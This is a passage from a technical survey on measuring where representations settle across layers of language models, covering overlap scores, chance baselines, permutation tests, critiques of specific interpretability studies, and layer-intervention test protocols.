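The sets can also consist of texts that a layer represents similarly. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, took 2,048 web texts and recorded the hidden state at the last token after each layer. For each text, they found the ten other texts whose states at that layer had the highest cosine similarity to its own. These neighbours stay the same if every state's coordinates are reordered, sign-flipped or rotated in the same way.

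Their score for two layers is the average share of neighbours in common:

$$M_k=\frac{1}{k\,n}\sum_x |U_k(x)\cap U'_k(x)|,$$

where $n$ is the number of texts, and $U_k(x)$ and $U'_k(x)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of text $x$ at the two layers. This differs from Jaccard similarity because it divides by $k$ rather than by the size of the union. If two layers agree on seven of ten neighbours, this score is 0.7 and the Jaccard similarity is 7/13, or 0.54. Random neighbours would give 10/2,047, or about 0.005.

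For one post about a climbing series, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. Wolfram and Schein found the same general pattern across 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters: neighbours changed from layer to layer within a model but were similar at corresponding depths of different models.

By this measure, a model's representation of a text keeps changing after the early layers. The model's prediction could still settle early, because the neighbours depend on everything in the hidden state. For example, many of the climbing post's neighbours at layer 10 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. A few outlier dimensions could also dominate the cosine and determine most of the neighbours.

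### How much overlap chance produces

Two sets of 100 neurons drawn at random from the same 3,072 share 3.26 neurons on average, because each member of the first set has a probability of 100/3,072 of being in the second. Together the sets contain about 196.7 distinct neurons, so the ratio of shared to distinct neurons is about 0.017. The table gives the general formula and several related ones. The first three formulas are ratios of expected counts, which closely approximate the average similarity when the sets or samples are large.

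| Case | Similarity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two random sets of $k$ units from $N$ | $k/(2N-k)$ | 100 from 3,072: 0.017 |
| Two independent units that both fire at rate $p$ | $p/(2-p)$ | 90% of inputs: 0.82 |
| Two independent units that fire at rates $p$ and $q$ | $pq/(p+q-pq)$ | 90% and 10% of inputs: 0.10 |
| Sets of different sizes | At most smaller/larger | 50 and 200 units: at most 0.25 |
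| Each set keeps all earlier members and adds equally many | $(n-1)/n$ at layer $n$ | Tenth layer: 0.9 |

No single threshold suits all units, because the similarity expected by chance rises with firing rate. By the rate formula, two unrelated units that each fire on 90% of tokens have a similarity of 0.82. Two that each fire on 1% have a similarity of only 0.005, so 0.1 would be 20 times chance. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* calls a feature novel if its best match in a reference dictionary scores below 0.1. Rare features often score below that by chance, so the study also drew 20 random firing sets of the same size for each feature. Rarity accounted for part of the apparent novelty, but the real features still overlapped with the reference dictionary more than the random sets did.

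#### Best matches without a baseline

Choosing the best of many matches raises the chance score further. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared sparse features from the middle of Pythia-70M with those of Mamba-130M, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state instead of using attention. Over 10 million tokens, they matched each of 12,288 Mamba features with the most similar of 32,768 Pythia features. The best scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. They counted a Mamba feature as aligned if its best score was above 0.35, which was true of 99.98% of them, and concluded that the two architectures learn much the same features.

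Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no chance baseline and suggest sampling random pairs of features in future work. Random pairs would still give too low a baseline, because each reported score is the highest of 32,768. Frequently active features could produce these scores without any shared meaning. A Mamba feature that fires on 40% of tokens has a similarity of 0.4 with any Pythia feature that fires on all of them. The narrow range of scores makes this explanation plausible, since thousands of features with different meanings would be unlikely to match their partners almost equally well.

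#### Sets that grow with depth

The last row of the table matters most for crystallisation. Suppose each layer's graph keeps every node from the previous graph and adds 50 more. The second graph has 100 nodes and shares 50 with the first, so their similarity is 0.5. The third shares 100 of its 150 nodes with the second, which gives 0.67. The similarity reaches 0.8 at the fifth layer and 0.9 (450/500) at the tenth.

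The tenth layer adds exactly as many nodes as the first. The curve rises quickly and then levels off only because the accumulated set grows, although the curve of a computation that is settling would look similar.

Plotting the number of new nodes at each layer avoids the problem, since that number would stay at 50 in this example. Comparing only nodes from layers that both graphs can contain also avoids it. The similarity would then be 1 throughout, and the apparent settling would disappear. The overlap that Palit and colleagues measured between attribution graphs reached about 0.9 at a similar depth (see "What overlap measurements have found").

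### A low score well above chance

Blicharz and Grunwald's study shows how a baseline can change how we interpret a low score. They looked for the parts of BERT that distinguish AI-written text from human writing. For each text, they took the hidden state at BERT's special first token after each of the 12 layers, which gave them 9,216 coordinates to choose from (768 per layer).

For each of six text generators, they trained a linear classifier 15 times on different splits of the data, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and recorded which coordinates kept a nonzero weight in each run. A coordinate counted as stable if at least 12 of the 15 runs selected it, so "stable" refers to consistency across runs, not across layers. Each generator had between 45 and 62 stable coordinates.

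Blicharz and Grunwald found an average similarity of only 0.073 between two generators' stable sets. This is still about 24 times the score of about 0.003 expected for random sets of the same sizes. An average pair shared roughly seven coordinates, compared with about 0.3 expected by chance.

Overlap was higher between two generators of the same kind, instruction-tuned or base, than between one of each. Pairs of instruction-tuned generators scored 0.08 to 0.24, and the two base models, GPT-2 and MPT, scored 0.12 with each other. No mixed pair scored above 0.05, and three mixed pairs shared no coordinates. All the texts came from the same six domains, which could lead the classifiers to choose some of the same coordinates, but the low overlap in the mixed pairs suggests that this effect is small.

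Repeated runs for a single generator give an upper reference point. Their average similarity was 0.67 to 0.76, so even the same task did not produce identical neuron sets. These values are somewhat inflated because any two runs shared roughly three quarters or more of their training texts.

#### A stricter baseline

The baseline of 0.003 assumes that all 9,216 coordinates are equally likely to be selected, but they are not. For the instruction-tuned generators, 30–36% of the stable coordinates were in the last layer, which contains only 8% of all coordinates. Two sets concentrated in the same layer will overlap more by chance.

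The published counts allow a rough correction for the most similar pair, Cohere and Mistral, with 62 and 45 stable coordinates. They had 40 and 24 in layers 1 to 10, 3 and 5 in layer 11, and 19 and 16 in layer 12. Random sets with the same counts would share

$$\frac{40\times24}{7680}+\frac{3\times5}{768}+\frac{19\times16}{768}\approx0.54$$

coordinates on average, compared with 0.30 under the simple baseline. The real sets shared 21. Their similarity of 0.244 therefore falls from 86 times chance to about 48 times chance. The conclusion survives, but almost half of the reported ratio came from the choice of baseline.

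### Shuffling the inputs

There is often no formula for the overlap expected by chance, because units fire at different rates and the researcher has searched for the best match. A permutation test accounts for both. It keeps each layer's readings but shuffles which input they belong to, so the reading for text 1 at layer 5 might be paired with the reading for text 734 at layer 6. This preserves every unit's firing rate but breaks the link between the layers. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a distribution of chance scores, and a real score above 95% of them is unlikely to be due to chance.

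Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used such shuffles to test the idea that different models converge on one representation of the world. They found that making models wider or deeper can by itself raise raw similarity scores. After they corrected the scores, most of the convergence in measures of overall geometry disappeared, but significant agreement on nearest neighbours remained, even between models trained on different kinds of data.

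The shuffled data must go through the same search as the real data, because the highest of many chance scores can be far above a typical one. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 42-layer one, for example, gives 1,344 pairs of layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis? (2026)* applies one shuffle to all layers and then picks the best-matching pair again. With firing sets, shuffling whole texts is also safer than shuffling single tokens, because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

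### Fresh prompts as a baseline

An overlap greater than chance shows only that two sets are related. To claim that they differ, we need to know how much the sets vary when nothing relevant has changed. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues measured this variation in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) for circuits, which are sets of connections between attention heads and MLPs that are enough to perform a task. The task was to copy a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. They extracted circuits from five Pythia models using prompts of rarer or more common tokens, and repeated each extraction three times with fresh prompts.

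In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for tokens of different frequency had an average similarity of 0.366, while circuits from fresh prompts in the same frequency band had a similarity of 0.385. The difference of 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.030) is distinguishable from zero but tiny compared with the variation between repeated extractions. The similarity of 0.366 is therefore not good evidence, on its own, that the model copies rare and common tokens in different ways.

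The raw scores are also hard to compare between models. The circuits contained about 31% of all connections in Pythia-70M and 2.8% in Pythia-1.4B. By the formula for independent units, the similarity expected by chance is about 0.18 in the smaller model and 0.014 in the larger one. Part of the smaller model's higher similarity, 0.763 between bands, is therefore due to its circuits containing a larger share of the connections.

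Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differing connections mattered by adding the connections found in only one band to the core shared by all of them. These additions improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band, so the different sets contributed to the same computation. Low overlap between active sets is therefore weak evidence that a computation is still changing, because a model may have several interchangeable ways to do the same thing.

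### Changing the size of the sets

A result that holds for only one value of $k$ may be an artefact of that choice. The similarity expected by chance also rises with $k$. For two sets of $k$ neurons drawn at random from 3,072, it is 0.002 at $k$ = 10, 0.017 at $k$ = 100 and 0.19 at $k$ = 1,000, and it reaches 1 when the sets include every neuron. A plot of similarity against $k$ should therefore show both the real and chance scores.

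Blicharz and Grunwald varied the penalty strength and the number of texts. With 7,500 texts for the GPT-4 generator, the similarity between repeated runs fell from 0.81 for sets of about 18 coordinates to 0.54 for sets of about 283. Larger sets overlap more by chance, so the fall probably reflects weaker coordinates that only some runs select.

With 500 texts, the penalty that Blicharz and Grunwald eventually used selected no coordinates for any generator. Every pair of empty sets received the maximum overlap score of 1, so an automatic search for the most stable setting would have chosen one that selected nothing. They avoided this by requiring at least 50 coordinates.

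Using more texts also appeared to help. At the chosen penalty, similarity for GPT-4 rose from 0.43 with 1,000 texts to 0.75 with 7,500. Part of this rise may come from reusing the same texts, because the pool held only about 10,000. Two random samples of 7,500 share about three quarters of their texts, compared with a tenth for samples of 1,000.

### Containment when the sizes differ

Jaccard similarity cannot distinguish a small set inside a large one from two sets that partly overlap. Containment can, because it divides by the size of one set:

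$$C(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}.$$

If all 50 members of A are among the 200 members of B, the Jaccard similarity is 0.25 but the containment of A in B is 1. In the growing graphs described earlier, the containment of each graph in the next is 1 at every layer, so the later graphs add nodes without dropping any. Containment also needs a baseline, because a random set has an expected containment of $|B|/N$ in B, which is high when B is large.

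Bayat Makou and colleagues used containment to show that circuits for rarer tokens included a larger share of the connections used for common tokens than the other way round. The circuits for rarer tokens were larger in most of the models, so some of this asymmetry is expected.

Containment changes how to interpret another result from Blicharz and Grunwald. They compared their classifier's selections with those of a simpler rule, which chose every coordinate that separated human from AI text well on its own. The two selections had a similarity of only 0.05 to 0.19 on the same data, and they concluded that the two methods select largely different coordinates.

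For GPT-4, however, the classifier selected about 74 coordinates and the simpler rule about 491, so the similarity could not have exceeded 74/491, or 0.15. It was 0.127. These averages imply that about 64 of the classifier's 74 coordinates were also in the larger set, a containment of 86%, compared with 5% expected by chance. The same calculation gives 66–71% for MPT, Mistral and LLaMA. The two sets clearly differed for GPT-2, with about 85 coordinates in each and only about 15 in common.

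## What overlap measurements have found

Published overlap measurements give very different depths for crystallisation, even within one model. In GPT-2 small, a group of neurons with a Jaccard similarity of 0.998 seems to exist only at the last layer, while more than half of the sparse features at each layer have no close match in the next. In Gemma-2-2B, the sparse features behind a concept score seem to settle by layers 8 to 12, at a similarity of about 0.9. Firing rates or the way the sets were constructed could on their own produce similarities close to both 0.998 and 0.9.

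### The core neurons of GPT-2's last layer

Balogh recorded which of the 3,072 neurons in layer 11 of GPT-2 small fired on each of 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. A neuron counted as firing if its activation was more than 0.1 away from zero. Neuron 2123, which Balogh calls the exception neuron, has an activation above 1 on 11.3% of tokens, often on word fragments. We call these exception tokens. Balogh then sorted 27 neurons into four groups.

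| Group | Neurons | Firing rate | Similarity within the group | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core (includes neuron 2123) | 5 | 90–100% of exception tokens | 0.91 to 0.998 | Push the output towards words such as "the" and "and" |
| Differentiators | 10 | 35–88% of exception tokens | 0.15 to 0.89 | Lower the scores of wrong candidates |
| Specialists | 5 | 14–37% of exception tokens | Below 0.15 | Respond to paragraph and clause boundaries |
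| Consensus | 7 | 79–91% of all tokens | Not given | Each follows one property of ordinary text, such as the middle of a clause |

These similarities compare sets of token positions. The published rates imply that the core's sets cover only the exception tokens. Neuron 2123 passes the 0.1 cut-off on 70.9% of all tokens, while the other core neurons pass it on roughly 90% or more. If the sets covered all tokens, its similarity to any of the others could be at most about 0.8, which is below the reported minimum.

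Neuron 2123 fires on every exception token by definition, so its similarity to any other neuron equals that neuron's firing rate on those tokens. A neuron that fires on 99.8% of them scores 0.998 regardless of what it responds to. Two independent neurons that each fire on 99.9% of the tokens also score 0.998. Balogh gives a chance figure of 0.90, but this assumes firing rates of 95%, and neurons in the core fire on up to 100% of exception tokens. Interpreting the measured 0.998 therefore requires the two neurons' individual firing rates. If both fire on 95% of exception tokens, they are silent on almost exactly the same tokens, which would be strong evidence of a link.

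Balogh also ran the analysis on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights and found a maximum similarity of 0.53. This control doesn't match the firing rates either. The exception neuron in the untrained model fired on about 64% of tokens, and two independent neurons firing at that rate would have a similarity of 0.47.

The rates are so high partly because the rule for firing ignores sign. GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2's MLPs, returns values as low as −0.17 for moderately negative inputs, so a neuron at −0.12 counts as firing, just as one at 3 does. Balogh tried cut-offs from 0.01 to 1 and reports that the core's similarity stayed at 0.45 or above, so the near-perfect overlap may hold only for some cut-offs.

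#### Is the last layer different?

The claim that this structure forms only at the last layer depends on a comparison with the other eleven layers. Balogh used 102,400 tokens to search each layer for an exception neuron and recorded the highest similarity found.

| Layer | Firing rate of the exception neuron | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 6–15% | 0.06–0.16 |
| 4–6 | 12–15% | 0.13–0.18 |
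| 7–9 | 25–36% | 0.26–0.36 |
| 10 | 38.5% | 0.384 |
| 11, automatic search | 10.9% | 0.123 |
| 11, known group | 11.3% | 0.998 |

In every row except the last, the similarity is close to the firing rate. We would expect this if the search used all tokens and compared the exception neuron with one that is active on almost all of them. A set containing 38.5% of the tokens has a similarity of 0.385 to the set of all tokens. The same comparison on exception tokens alone would give almost 1, as in the last row.

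This explanation is an inference from the numbers, but it would also account for why the automatic search failed to find the known group at layer 11. If it is right, the gap between 0.384 and 0.998 comes largely from a change in which tokens are counted, and earlier layers might also have a "core".

Other neurons in layer 11 provide better evidence of coordination. If the seven consensus neurons fired independently at their published rates, all seven would be active on about 32% of tokens, only slightly less than the 38% observed. The neurons are clearly related, mainly because they switch off together on a few unusual tokens. All seven were silent on 206 of 204,800 tokens, where independence predicts fewer than one.

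Two of the differentiators have a similarity of 0.889. One of Balogh's tables lists their firing rates on exception tokens as 8.3% and 7.4%. At those rates, chance would give a similarity of 0.04 and the highest possible value is 0.89, so the rarer neuron almost never fires without the other. However, another table lists firing rates of 35–88% for the whole group, and at the top of that range chance alone would give a similarity of 0.79.

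The core looks more like a constant than a switch. It accounts for 54% of the MLP output's size on exception tokens, but removing it raises perplexity by only 0.2%, while removing the differentiators, which account for 23%, raises it by 1.3%. Neurons that fire nearly all the time would behave like the core, because they add much the same vector at every position.

Balogh predicts that GPT-2 medium, with 24 layers, and GPT-2 large, with 36, will have an equivalent structure in their final MLP rather than at layer 11. The prediction is untested. A fair test would apply the same search to every layer, use the same kind of tokens throughout, and compare the results with shuffled firing patterns that preserve each neuron's firing rate.

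### Matching sparse features between neighbouring layers

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) examined whether features persist from layer to layer, which a group of neurons within one layer can't show. Also working in GPT-2 small, it used existing sparse autoencoders, one per layer with 24,576 features each, and recorded when every feature fired over 10 million tokens. It then linked features in neighbouring layers by Jaccard similarity, activation correlation and two measures of containment, "necessity" and "sufficiency". Necessity is the share of the later feature's firings at which the earlier one also fires, and sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's firings at which the later one also fires.

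The main count treated a feature as passed on if it had a correlation of at least 0.95 with some feature in the next layer. More than half of the features at each layer failed this test, and in the later layers about 80% did. By this measure, GPT-2's features never settle. The study suggests that early layers build features for later use and that the model drops them afterwards.

Two features that fire often are unlikely to reach a correlation of 0.95 by chance, though according to the study, links between pairs with fewer than about ten joint firings may be spurious. The threshold is a bigger concern, because a feature whose best match has a correlation of 0.94 counts as gone. So is the use of separate dictionaries, which may divide the same content differently. For example, one layer-2 feature responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related layer-4 feature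 responds mainly to evidence in court. If a fifth of the layer-2 feature's firings were about courts and the layer-4 feature fired on exactly those, necessity would be 1 but the Jaccard similarity would be only 0.2.

The researchers checked whether the features that disappeared were still present in the next layer but missing from its dictionary. They took the part of that layer's state that the dictionary failed to rebuild, measured it along each old feature's direction, and found no sign of the old features. However, a concept could still be present in a different direction, or the next dictionary could represent it with several features. The study itself suggests that features split or merge.

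Some features that appear new are combinations of features from earlier layers. A layer-2 feature for Estonia fires almost only when two layer-1 features are both active, one for the Baltic region and one that responds to place names, especially Estonian ones. The information was already available at layer 1, although no single feature there represented it.

The features that do persist form long chains. One chain for panic and anxiety runs through layers 0 to 5, and each feature has a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the next. Features can still drift along such a chain. If we treat each correlation as the cosine of an angle and add up the angles, the six links guarantee a correlation of only 0.40 between the first and last features.

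All these links depend on the text used to record the firings. *Mechanistic Permutability* avoids this by matching features through their dictionary weights, after adjusting for each feature's activation threshold. It reports that the method tracks features well across the layers of Gemma 2. Matching weights works best when a feature keeps the same direction from one layer to the next, so basis drift could hide some matches.

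### One dictionary for all layers

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) removed the need for matching by training a single sparse autoencoder on the states from every layer of a model. In their standard setting, the dictionary has 64 times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions, and 32 units are active for each state. They applied it mainly to Pythia models. Because the residual stream carries information forward, they expected a unit to switch on at some layer and stay on.

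Lawson and colleagues found that a unit was often active at just one layer on a given token, but that the layer differed from token to token. They measured this across 10 million tokens by calculating the variance of the layer number at which a unit is active. If a unit fires only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half, the variance is 0 for any one token and 9 over all tokens. On average, the variance over all tokens was about a hundred times the variance for a single token.

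A stable set of units would give the opposite result, but this doesn't show that the information disappears. Only the 32 strongest units count as active, so a unit can drop out because others have grown, even if its own direction is unchanged. In Pythia-160M, which has 49,152 units, two unrelated sets of 32 would have a similarity of about 0.0003 by chance, so units could persist far more often than chance and still usually last for only one layer.

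Lawson and colleagues tested whether basis drift was the main reason units did not stay active across more layers. They passed each state through its layer's tuned-lens translator before encoding it, and reversed the translation afterwards. This did not clearly keep units active for more layers, as it should have if drift were the main cause. The translators did make the states easier to reconstruct. In Pythia-160M, the share of variance the dictionary left unexplained fell from 10.6% to 8.8%.

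The result suggests that drift is not the whole explanation, but a tuned lens is an imperfect correction. Its translators are trained to match next-token predictions, which puts little pressure on them to correct drift in directions that barely affect the output. Model size had a clearer effect. In larger models, the states of neighbouring layers were more similar and units were active at more layers.

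### Texts on the same subject

In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) compared different texts at the same layer as part of a method for detecting requests outside a system's intended subject. They used Gemma-2-2B and a dictionary of about 16,000 sparse features at each layer. For each text, they averaged every feature's activation over the tokens, removed features that are common in general text, and kept the ten strongest. They calculated the Jaccard similarity between these sets of features for pairs of texts from the same category, such as business news.

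The average similarity between the neuron sets was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again near the end. Shaheen and Mendelson describe layers 0–4 as lexical, 6–18 as semantic and 20–25 as specific to the input. Because the agreement between the sets falls after the middle layers, it does not crystallise in the strict sense.

Two random sets of ten features from 16,000 would have a similarity of about 0.0003, and almost any pair of real texts will exceed that. Without a baseline from texts in different categories, the peak might only mean that all news stories activate the same features for journalistic style in the middle layers. Removing features that are common in general text doesn't rule this out, because features for journalistic style could be rare in general text but common in news.

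Shaheen and Mendelson found some evidence that the features distinguish categories. They listed the features active in texts from one category, then scored new texts by how well they matched the list. A text from the category scored higher than one from another category in about 84% of comparisons. When they used pairs of features from successive layers, this rose to 92%. These figures aren't broken down by layer, so they don't show whether the middle layers supply the information.

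In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neuron sets between exam subjects. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 36-layer model, questions from the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and recorded the activations of its MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt. For each subject, they averaged each neuron's activation over the training questions and selected the 500 neurons with the highest averages at each layer.

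At layer 5, nearly all pairs of subjects shared many neurons. At layers 15 and 25, related subjects still overlapped strongly but unrelated ones much less, and the contrast was clearest at layer 25. At layer 35, overlap increased again across all subjects. Each layer has about 11,000 neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share about 23, or 4.5%. Averaging over many questions also raises the overlap, because it favours neurons that are active on almost everything.

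The overlap at layer 5 may be high because the prompts probably end in much the same way and little information from the question has reached the last token in the early layers. The increase at layer 35 could also come from the format, since every question requires the model to choose an answer option. Neither explanation involves the model's knowledge of the subject. Recording at a subject-specific word in the question might show differences in much earlier layers.

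When Pan and colleagues amplified each subject's top neurons one layer at a time, validation accuracy rose most at a different depth, layer 18, where it gained 1.17 points. Accuracy rose at 21 of the 36 layers, but this is weak evidence that amplification helps, because an intervention with no real effect would also appear to help at about half of them.

The mid-depth results fit together if a model's subject knowledge is most prominent in its middle layers. Texts on one subject would then share more features there, as in Gemma, and texts on different subjects would share fewer neurons, as in Qwen. But the Gemma measurements don't compare texts across subjects, and the Qwen measurements don't compare questions within a subject, so confirming the pattern would require both comparisons in the same model.

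### Attribution graphs that level off at 0.9

Of these measurements, the attribution graphs of Palit and colleagues come closest to capturing the idea of a computation that stops changing. The values level off near 0.9 in Gemma-2-2B, with one prompt per concept. From this, they conclude that the model assembles the circuit early and later only refines it.

The appendix does not state whether the graphs are nested. Its description of the method shows that the pools of features are, because every feature available to one layer's graph is also available to the next layer's. The graphs themselves need not be nested, because the method selects the features behind 80% of the effect separately for each layer, and each layer's probe has its own direction.

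With layers numbered from 0, a baseline of steadily growing nested sets gives a similarity of 0.89 at layer 8 and 0.92 at layer 12. The published curve reaches 0.9 over the same range, so its rise is not evidence that the circuit is settling.

After layer 12, the measured similarity falls slightly below the steady-growth baseline. By layer 25 the baseline reaches 0.96, while the measured value stays near 0.9. The later graphs therefore change somewhat more than they would under steady growth, either because they add more features or because they lose some old ones. The toxicity graphs at layer 22 contain about 356 features on average. Two graphs of that size with a similarity of 0.9 share about 337 features, and each has about 19 that the other lacks.

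The type of dictionary also raises the overlap. Palit and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature from layer 3 can contribute directly to the MLP output of any later layer. A persistent signal can then remain a single node in all later graphs, whereas with a separate dictionary for each layer it would appear as a new node each time. The cross-layer design makes the graphs easier to read, but it also builds in some of the stability that the Jaccard curve measures.

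Palit and colleagues also cite a similarity of at least 0.90 between consecutive layers as confirmation that their belief points lie in a stable region. The nested baseline meets that threshold at every layer from 9 onwards, including all four belief points in Gemma-2-2B. A proper test of stability would compare only features from layers that both graphs can contain.

Overlap between concepts needs a different baseline, which is the overlap between graphs for the same concept. Graphs for truthfulness and reasoning had an average similarity below 0.07 at every pair of layers, with the highest values when both layers were early or both were late. Palit and colleagues take this as evidence that the two concepts use largely separate circuits. But they also describe 0.07 as within the low range they saw between graphs for the same concept. If graphs for two prompts about truthfulness overlap almost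 as little, the low similarity reflects variation between prompts and is weak evidence of separate circuits.

Overlap measurements show a recurring core of features within each concept. The features that best predict a probe's score appear in the graphs for different prompts 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Some of that difference probably comes from how the features were selected, since a feature that appears in only one or two of a hundred prompts can hardly predict the score well. A comparison with other features of the same overall frequency would show how much of the difference remains.

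### Why the depths differ

The studies use the same word, overlap, for measurements of different objects.

| Study | Members of each set | Sets compared | Depth pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balogh | Tokens on which a neuron fires | Neurons within one layer | Highest at the last layer |
| *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* | Tokens on which a sparse feature fires | Features in neighbouring layers | No settling; most turnover in later layers |
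| Lawson and colleagues | Layers at which a shared unit is active | One token and many tokens | Often one layer per token |
| Shaheen and Mendelson | Ten strongest sparse features | Texts in one category | Highest in the middle |
| Pan and colleagues | 500 most active neurons | Exam subjects | Most subject-specific at layer 25 of 36 |
| Palit and colleagues | Features behind a probe's score | Neighbouring layers, same prompt | About 0.9 from layers 8–12 |

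Two of the studies use sparse features in Gemma-2-2B but measure different kinds of agreement. Shaheen and Mendelson find that agreement between texts falls after the middle layers, while Palit and colleagues find that agreement between one layer's attribution graph and the next holds steady through the last layers. Both findings can be true. For example, suppose two business stories activate the same features at layer 12 and different ones at layer 24. The similarity between the stories falls, but each story's graph at layer 24 still contains its features from layer 12 and below, so it remains similar to the graph before it.

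Similarly, in GPT-2 small, a group of neurons at layer 11 could have a clear joint role even while most sparse features change in the last few layers, because the neurons' similarity to each other doesn't depend on what layer 10 contained. Balogh's result would be evidence about where a role exists, but not about whether the model's features have stopped changing.

Only the comparisons between layers address that second question, and their results depend heavily on the dictionary. Separate dictionaries can make a persistent concept look new at each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can make it look permanent. A shared dictionary is intermediate in design, yet it showed little persistence on single tokens. These measurements also come from different models and use different rules for what counts as active, so they can't show how much of the disagreement is due to the dictionary. Training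 all three kinds on one model, and comparing them on the same prompts with shuffled baselines, would separate the model's own turnover from turnover created by the dictionaries.

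## Testing a located layer by intervention

Lenses, probes and overlap scores only measure hidden states, so they can show that an answer is readable after layer 8, but not that the model's output depends on that layer. Testing this requires changing something at the layer and measuring the effect on the output. The result often differs from what these measurements suggest. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes text, sound and images as input. It found that emotion was easiest to read after the last layer, but adding an emotion there had almost no effect on what the model wrote.

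### What a curve leaves open

A concept that layer 3 wrote can still be readable at layer 8 even if layer 8 adds nothing. Later layers may also not use the concept, as with "Spanish" in the J-lens experiments when the model continued a Spanish passage.

Overlap curves can also mislead, since neurons that fire on any text can make a set look stable. And a layer can be essential without changing any curve, for example if it copies information from the token "France" to the token "is" in a form that no probe can decode until a later layer.

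### A test protocol

Three kinds of intervention are common, and they test different claims.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping | Passes the state around a layer, so the layer adds nothing | The output needs this layer's computation |
| Patching | Replaces a hidden state with the state from another prompt | The state at this position determines the answer |
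| Steering | Adds a chosen direction to a hidden state | Later layers respond to this direction |

A test of one candidate layer could then go as follows:

1. Before running anything, write down the candidate layer, the intervention and the size of effect that would support the claim. Someone who tries every layer and reports the most striking one will always find a special layer.
2. Intervene at the candidate and at several layers before and after it, with the same strength each time.
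3. Repeat the test with a control of equal size. For steering, this is a random direction of the same length. For skipping, it is another block with the same number of layers. For patching, it is a state from a prompt that has the same answer.
4. Measure the target behaviour, such as how often the model answers "Paris".
5. Measure general damage, such as perplexity on unrelated text or accuracy on another task.

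Suppose a lens shows "Paris" crystallising at layer 8 of a 12-layer model given the prompt "The capital of France is". Skipping layer 9, 10 or 11 should then rarely change the answer. Replacing the last token's state after layer 8 with the one from "The capital of Spain is" should usually make the model answer "Madrid". The same patch after layer 4 should often fail, because later layers can still read "France" from the original prompt.

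It would count against the candidate if the control changed the answer as often as the real intervention, or if skipping layer 10 changed it as often as skipping layer 8. General damage to the model might also explain the effect. If skipping layer 8 cuts accuracy on capitals from 90% to 40% while perplexity rises from 20 to 21, the damage is specific. But if perplexity rises to 400, the model can barely write at all, so the drop in accuracy isn't evidence about capitals in particular.

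Few published tests include every step. For example, causal basis extraction compares effects on the lens with effects on the model but does not measure general damage, and the test that removed probe-only and output-only features had no random control.

### Deleting and swapping layers

In 2024, Lad and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, intervening on every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using text from the Pile. They either deleted a layer or swapped it with its neighbour, for example by running layer 6 before layer 5. In the middle of the models, swapping did less harm than deleting, which suggests that some neighbouring layers can work in either order.

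Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, with the output spreading over many tokens rather than collapsing onto one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same.

The 72–95% of top predictions kept after deleting a layer is an average over ordinary text, so a middle layer could still be important for a particular concept. If capitals were recalled entirely in one layer and made up 0.1% of the text, deleting that layer would barely change the average. The experiment is more useful as a baseline for how much general damage to expect from deleting any layer at a given depth.

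From these results and several curves, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join the pieces of a word or name | Deleting the first layer is catastrophic; early attention favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features from context | Probe accuracy rises while next-token predictions stay spread out |
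| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate tokens | Entropy falls; neurons that promote particular tokens become common, peaking at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common; running late layers twice lowers entropy |

The boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling has the weakest causal support because the evidence for it is mainly curves. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can contain several stages and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

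#### What later work confirmed and revised

Later studies support the evidence for detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) showed that some of it is visible in a model's weights, without running the model. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) then used patching to locate it in the first 6–30% of layers across twelve models. A few attention heads in layer 1 pass a weak signal from the preceding piece of a word to its last piece, and that layer's MLP combines the two. The location depended on how a model encodes token positions rather than on its size, so detokenization can happen at layer 2 in one model and layer 9 in another with the same number of layers.

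The later stages look different in Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, which mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added. If $\Delta_l$ is the vector that layer $l$ normally adds and $\bar\Delta_l$ is what it adds after the skip, the relative change is

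$$\frac{\|\Delta_l-\bar\Delta_l\|}{\|\Delta_l\|}.$$

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. The second half still mattered for predicting the next token. To separate this role from a layer's influence on later positions, they skipped the layer only at earlier positions and looked at the effect on later ones. Skipping a second-half layer this way had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top.

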